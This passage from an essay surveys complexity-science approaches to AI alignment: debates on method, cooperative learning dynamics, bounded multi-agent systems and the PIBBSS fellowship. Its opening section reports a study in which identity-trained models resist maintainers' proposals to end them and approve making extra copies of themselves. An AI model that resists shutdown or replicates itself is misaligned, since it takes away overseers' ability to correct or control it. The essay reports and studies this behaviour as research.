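Kulveit's experiments on identity relied on models' ratings of descriptions. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) instead trained models to adopt the identities described. They trained a separate version of each of five open models for each identity: its weights, the running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each identity stated only what "I" refers to and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho removed anything from the dialogues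 that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

They then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these five things and leave the others alone, without reducing performance. Models became more likely to reject the proposal when it threatened what they had learned to identify with. The increase was 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to the other proposals fell more often than it rose, so the training redirected the models' resistance rather than making them more protective of themselves in general. The dialogues never said that ceasing to exist is bad, so the models presumably got that idea from their earlier training on human text.

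Untrained models almost never said that an identical deployment elsewhere was themselves, while models that identified with their weights said so 70 per cent of the time. The models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown and deletion in 74 per cent of cases if an identical copy would take over, but in only 18 per cent if an unrelated model would. Untrained models approved in 47 and 58 per cent of cases, respectively. A developer who tested only one kind of replacement could badly misjudge how a model would react to another.

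No identity in the study looks safe in every respect. Models that identified with their family became much more willing to let a maintainer change their weights, goal or preferences, which seems good for human control. But in 42 per cent of cases they approved making an extra copy of themselves that would not help with the task, compared with 15 per cent for untrained models. Several of the trained identities also led models to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when they controlled its design. All of these were choices in written scenarios, and a model that declines deletion in a scenario might not try to prevent a real one.

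Hao and Ho take the idea of a model that identifies with its lineage from Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, but they also draw on philosophers of personal identity such as Derek Parfit and on earlier research into models that claim to be conscious. Here, the framing helped produce a testable question even without a mathematical theory of superagents.

### Does complexity science have a method?

Some critics doubt that good questions are enough. In a 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, told Nora Ammann that he considered complex-systems thinking "usually a trap". His main reason was that researchers make progress together when they share a method for settling disagreements. Mathematicians can build on each other's theorems because they accept the same standard of proof, and experimenters have statistics. Work that combines many disciplines often starts without such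 a standard, so researchers may be unable to build on its results.

Ammann conceded that much of what is called complex-systems research is hollow, and she did not want to defend the label. But she thought the better work shares methods, which come from physics, network science and the study of dynamical systems. On her account, complexity science is organised around methods that it applies to many subjects, whereas most sciences are organised around a subject, such as living things or markets. For example, the threshold for the spread of cheating has the same form as the threshold for an epidemic, so a better way to estimate one would probably work for the other.

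Kulveit similarly, but more bluntly, describes good complexity science as physics applied to real systems. If so, its results can accumulate much as those of physics do. Readers can also roughly identify hollow work by its use of terms such as "phase transition" without the mathematics that gives them meaning.

David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, instead defines the field by its subject. He told the physicist Sean Carroll in 2023 that complexity scientists study "teleonomic matter", or matter with purpose. In his view, all complex systems carry an internal record of the world they live in, as a microbe does in its genes and an animal does in its brain. Krakauer excludes hurricanes and the Milky Way because they have no such record, although many of his colleagues treat self-organising patterns like these as standard examples of complex systems.

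Krakauer's test also separates adaptation from mere motion. Biologists often picture evolution as a ball climbing a hill, where height stands for fitness. He thinks this picture is wrong because a ball contains no record of where it has been. An evolving population is more like someone mapping the hill while walking over it, because its genes come to hold information about its surroundings.

Krakauer is relaxed about method. He told Carroll that networks and power laws are useful tools, but that they appear throughout the universe and researchers who fixate on them lose sight of what they are studying. This view conflicts with Ammann's defence of the field, and it doesn't answer Habryka's objection, because people can share a subject for a long time without agreeing on how to settle anything. Krakauer does think the field has a paradigm, which he traces to the machines of the Industrial Revolution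 and to work between about 1840 and 1870 on heat engines, natural selection, automatic control and mechanical computing. Two years later, in *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he remarked that it is difficult to say what any field of inquiry is.

Garrett Baker's essay *On Complexity Science* takes a middle position, describing a "long and confused love-hate relationship" with the field. The field's main textbook compares the coming theory to a half-excavated mosaic but never makes the picture quite clear, and its formal definition seems to Baker to fit any dynamical system. An imaginary spokesperson in the essay says that complexity scientists simulate toy scenarios and draw sweeping conclusions, usually that something is hard to predict. But the spokesperson also cites a success, an index of economic complexity built on network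 theory, which the essay credits with predicting economic growth better than any other measure.

Krakauer's definition, which Baker came across through Ammann, made sense of the field's odd mixture of subjects. Economics, neuroscience and ecology all bear on how particles would interact if they could think, while physics and probability theory supply the tools. One reader suspected that "thinking" was standing in for "difficult", because unthinking things like swirling fluids are hard to predict and people are often easy to predict. An employee whose salary stops, for example, will almost certainly quit. Baker answered that difficulty alone gives no reason to expect the same problems and solutions in all these fields.

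Another reader complained that the field asks interesting questions but that its answers and methods offer little. Baker partly agreed but thought this mattered less than it seems, because many useful results are shallow. Baker expected newcomers to find complexity science disappointingly shallow but impressively applicable compared with the most theoretical alignment research. That seems a reasonable judgment of the work in the table too. The result about cheating is mathematically simple, but it explains why the same coders spread cheats on hard problems and not on easy ones, which is the sort of explanation the critic of systems thinking asked for.

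### A tipping point between two learners

*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed plan for combining complexity science with AI research. Its fourteen authors include researchers from the Santa Fe Institute and Google DeepMind. They observe that complexity scientists usually study very simple agents to understand cooperation, while researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning build sophisticated agents to improve it. The reinforcement learning simulations require a lot of computation and are noisy and hard to interpret, so Barfuss and colleagues propose replacing them, where possible, with equations that describe the average course of learning.

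In the example, two agents share a resource. An agent gains immediately by exploiting the other, but each agent that does so adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the resource collapses at that step. Both agents lose 5 points a step during a collapse, which lasts 100 steps on average. What they learn depends on a discount factor, which sets how much weight they give future rewards. At 0.7, for instance, a reward one step away counts 70 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts 49 per cent as much.

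When the discount factor is below about 0.7, both agents always learn to exploit, and above about 0.85 they always learn to cooperate. In between, the outcome depends on how they started. If the discount factor rises slowly while they learn, they switch to cooperation at about 0.83, but if it then falls, they keep cooperating until about 0.7. Two pairs of agents with a discount factor of 0.75 can therefore behave in opposite ways, depending on their histories. Restoring cooperation would take a larger change than preserving it.

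Learning also slows near the switch. At a discount factor of about 0.75, it takes roughly twice as long as at low ones and ten times as long as at high ones. Ecologists use this kind of slowing as an early warning that a system is about to tip, and Barfuss and colleagues suggest that developers could do the same with groups of learning agents.

They leave open five areas of research: how different learning rules are related, when abrupt changes and dependence on history occur, how abilities such as modelling other minds affect cooperation, how cooperation arises in large and varied groups, and which environments favour it. They think it highly likely that the same phenomena appear in much larger systems. Nobody has established when this happens, and the agents in the example are far simpler than a language model. Much of this agenda would probably exist without any interest in AI alignment,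 since its stated motive is environmental sustainability.

### Limited agents and a family tree of agents

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues are more directly interested in safety in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They want developers to build systems out of agents with deliberately limited abilities, and they ask which limits produce which abilities. For example, one chess program might look up the best move it has stored for each position, while another calculates ahead. Extra memory improves only the first, and extra time per move improves only the second, so a developer who wants to limit either program has to know how it works. Engineers know many ways to shrink a model while keeping its abilities, but they know much less about how to remove chosen abilities and keep the rest.

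One attraction of such systems is that economists' tools, including auctions, voting rules and reputation systems, apply to many agents but not to one. Hyland and colleagues accept that these tools bring the usual problems of collusion and capture, and that a single agent may do better when a task needs one long chain of reasoning. They also acknowledge that a coordinator with full access and general abilities would recreate the single powerful system at a higher level, and suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates or having several check one another. It is still unclear how much capability a system would lose under such limits, and whether companies have any reason to adopt them depends on how large that loss is.

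The Equilibria Network's "Phylogeny of Agents" project would trace how different fields arrived at their own descriptions of an "agent", as biologists trace the descent of species. For example, an economist can describe an ant colony as a market in which strong scent trails act as prices, a biologist can describe it as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist can describe it as a system that stores memories in its trails. The researchers hope this history will help predict which descriptions people can safely combine.

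The project's main example is a firm run entirely by AI agents. An economist may find that the firm obeys regulations and maximises shareholder value. A decision theorist may find that its agents pursue exactly the objectives they were set. But a specialist in cooperation might see it pushing its rivals into a dangerous race, and a biologist might see a system so finely tuned for efficiency that one shock could ruin it. The project concludes that the same firm can be both aligned and misaligned, depending on which kind of agent one takes it to be.

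The example gives good reason to test such a firm in several ways. It is less clear that the example involves several kinds of agency, because one could simply say that the firm serves its shareholders and endangers everyone else. A family tree of descriptions would prove useful if it predicted a conflict between two methods that their users had not noticed. So far the project is mainly a proposal, with a workshop and research programme planned for autumn 2025.

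### Who does the work

Ammann co-founded Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), the main route into this research for people from other fields. The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI* gives the organisation's original name as Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). Its fellowship, still called PIBBSS, pairs researchers in subjects such as neuroscience, ecology and political theory with AI safety mentors for about three months. According to PIBBSS, more than 73 people have completed the fellowship since 2022. The organisation held a round in London in summer 2026 and scheduled the first winter round, with about 20 fellows, for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

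The fellowship is a bet that Habryka was partly wrong. He thought that general ability matters more than a mixture of backgrounds, and that people without a common method have trouble building on one another's work. Former fellows have gone on to AI companies, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggests that the programme finds capable people. It doesn't show that their knowledge of ecology or political theory contributed to their success, and many of them work on subjects unrelated to hierarchical agency.

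Far fewer people work on the framing itself. Shallow Review estimates that 5 to 10 full-time researchers work on an agenda it calls "Aligning what?", which treats institutions, markets, cultures and the drives within one AI as things to align. The review lists Ngo, Kulveit, Softmax and the AI Objectives Institute, among others. The figure can't include everyone doing related work, since Softmax alone has more staff than that, and *Collective cooperative intelligence*, one of the agenda's listed outputs, has fourteen authors. It is probably best read as a rough count of the effort that goes into the shared ideas.

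So few people work in this area that their failure to find a vertical game theory is only weak evidence that none exists. It is still some evidence, because Kulveit's group has been aware of the problem since 2022. Research on cheating and identity has progressed faster, partly because a small team can test those questions on existing models within months, whereas nobody knows what a first step towards defining kindness would look like.
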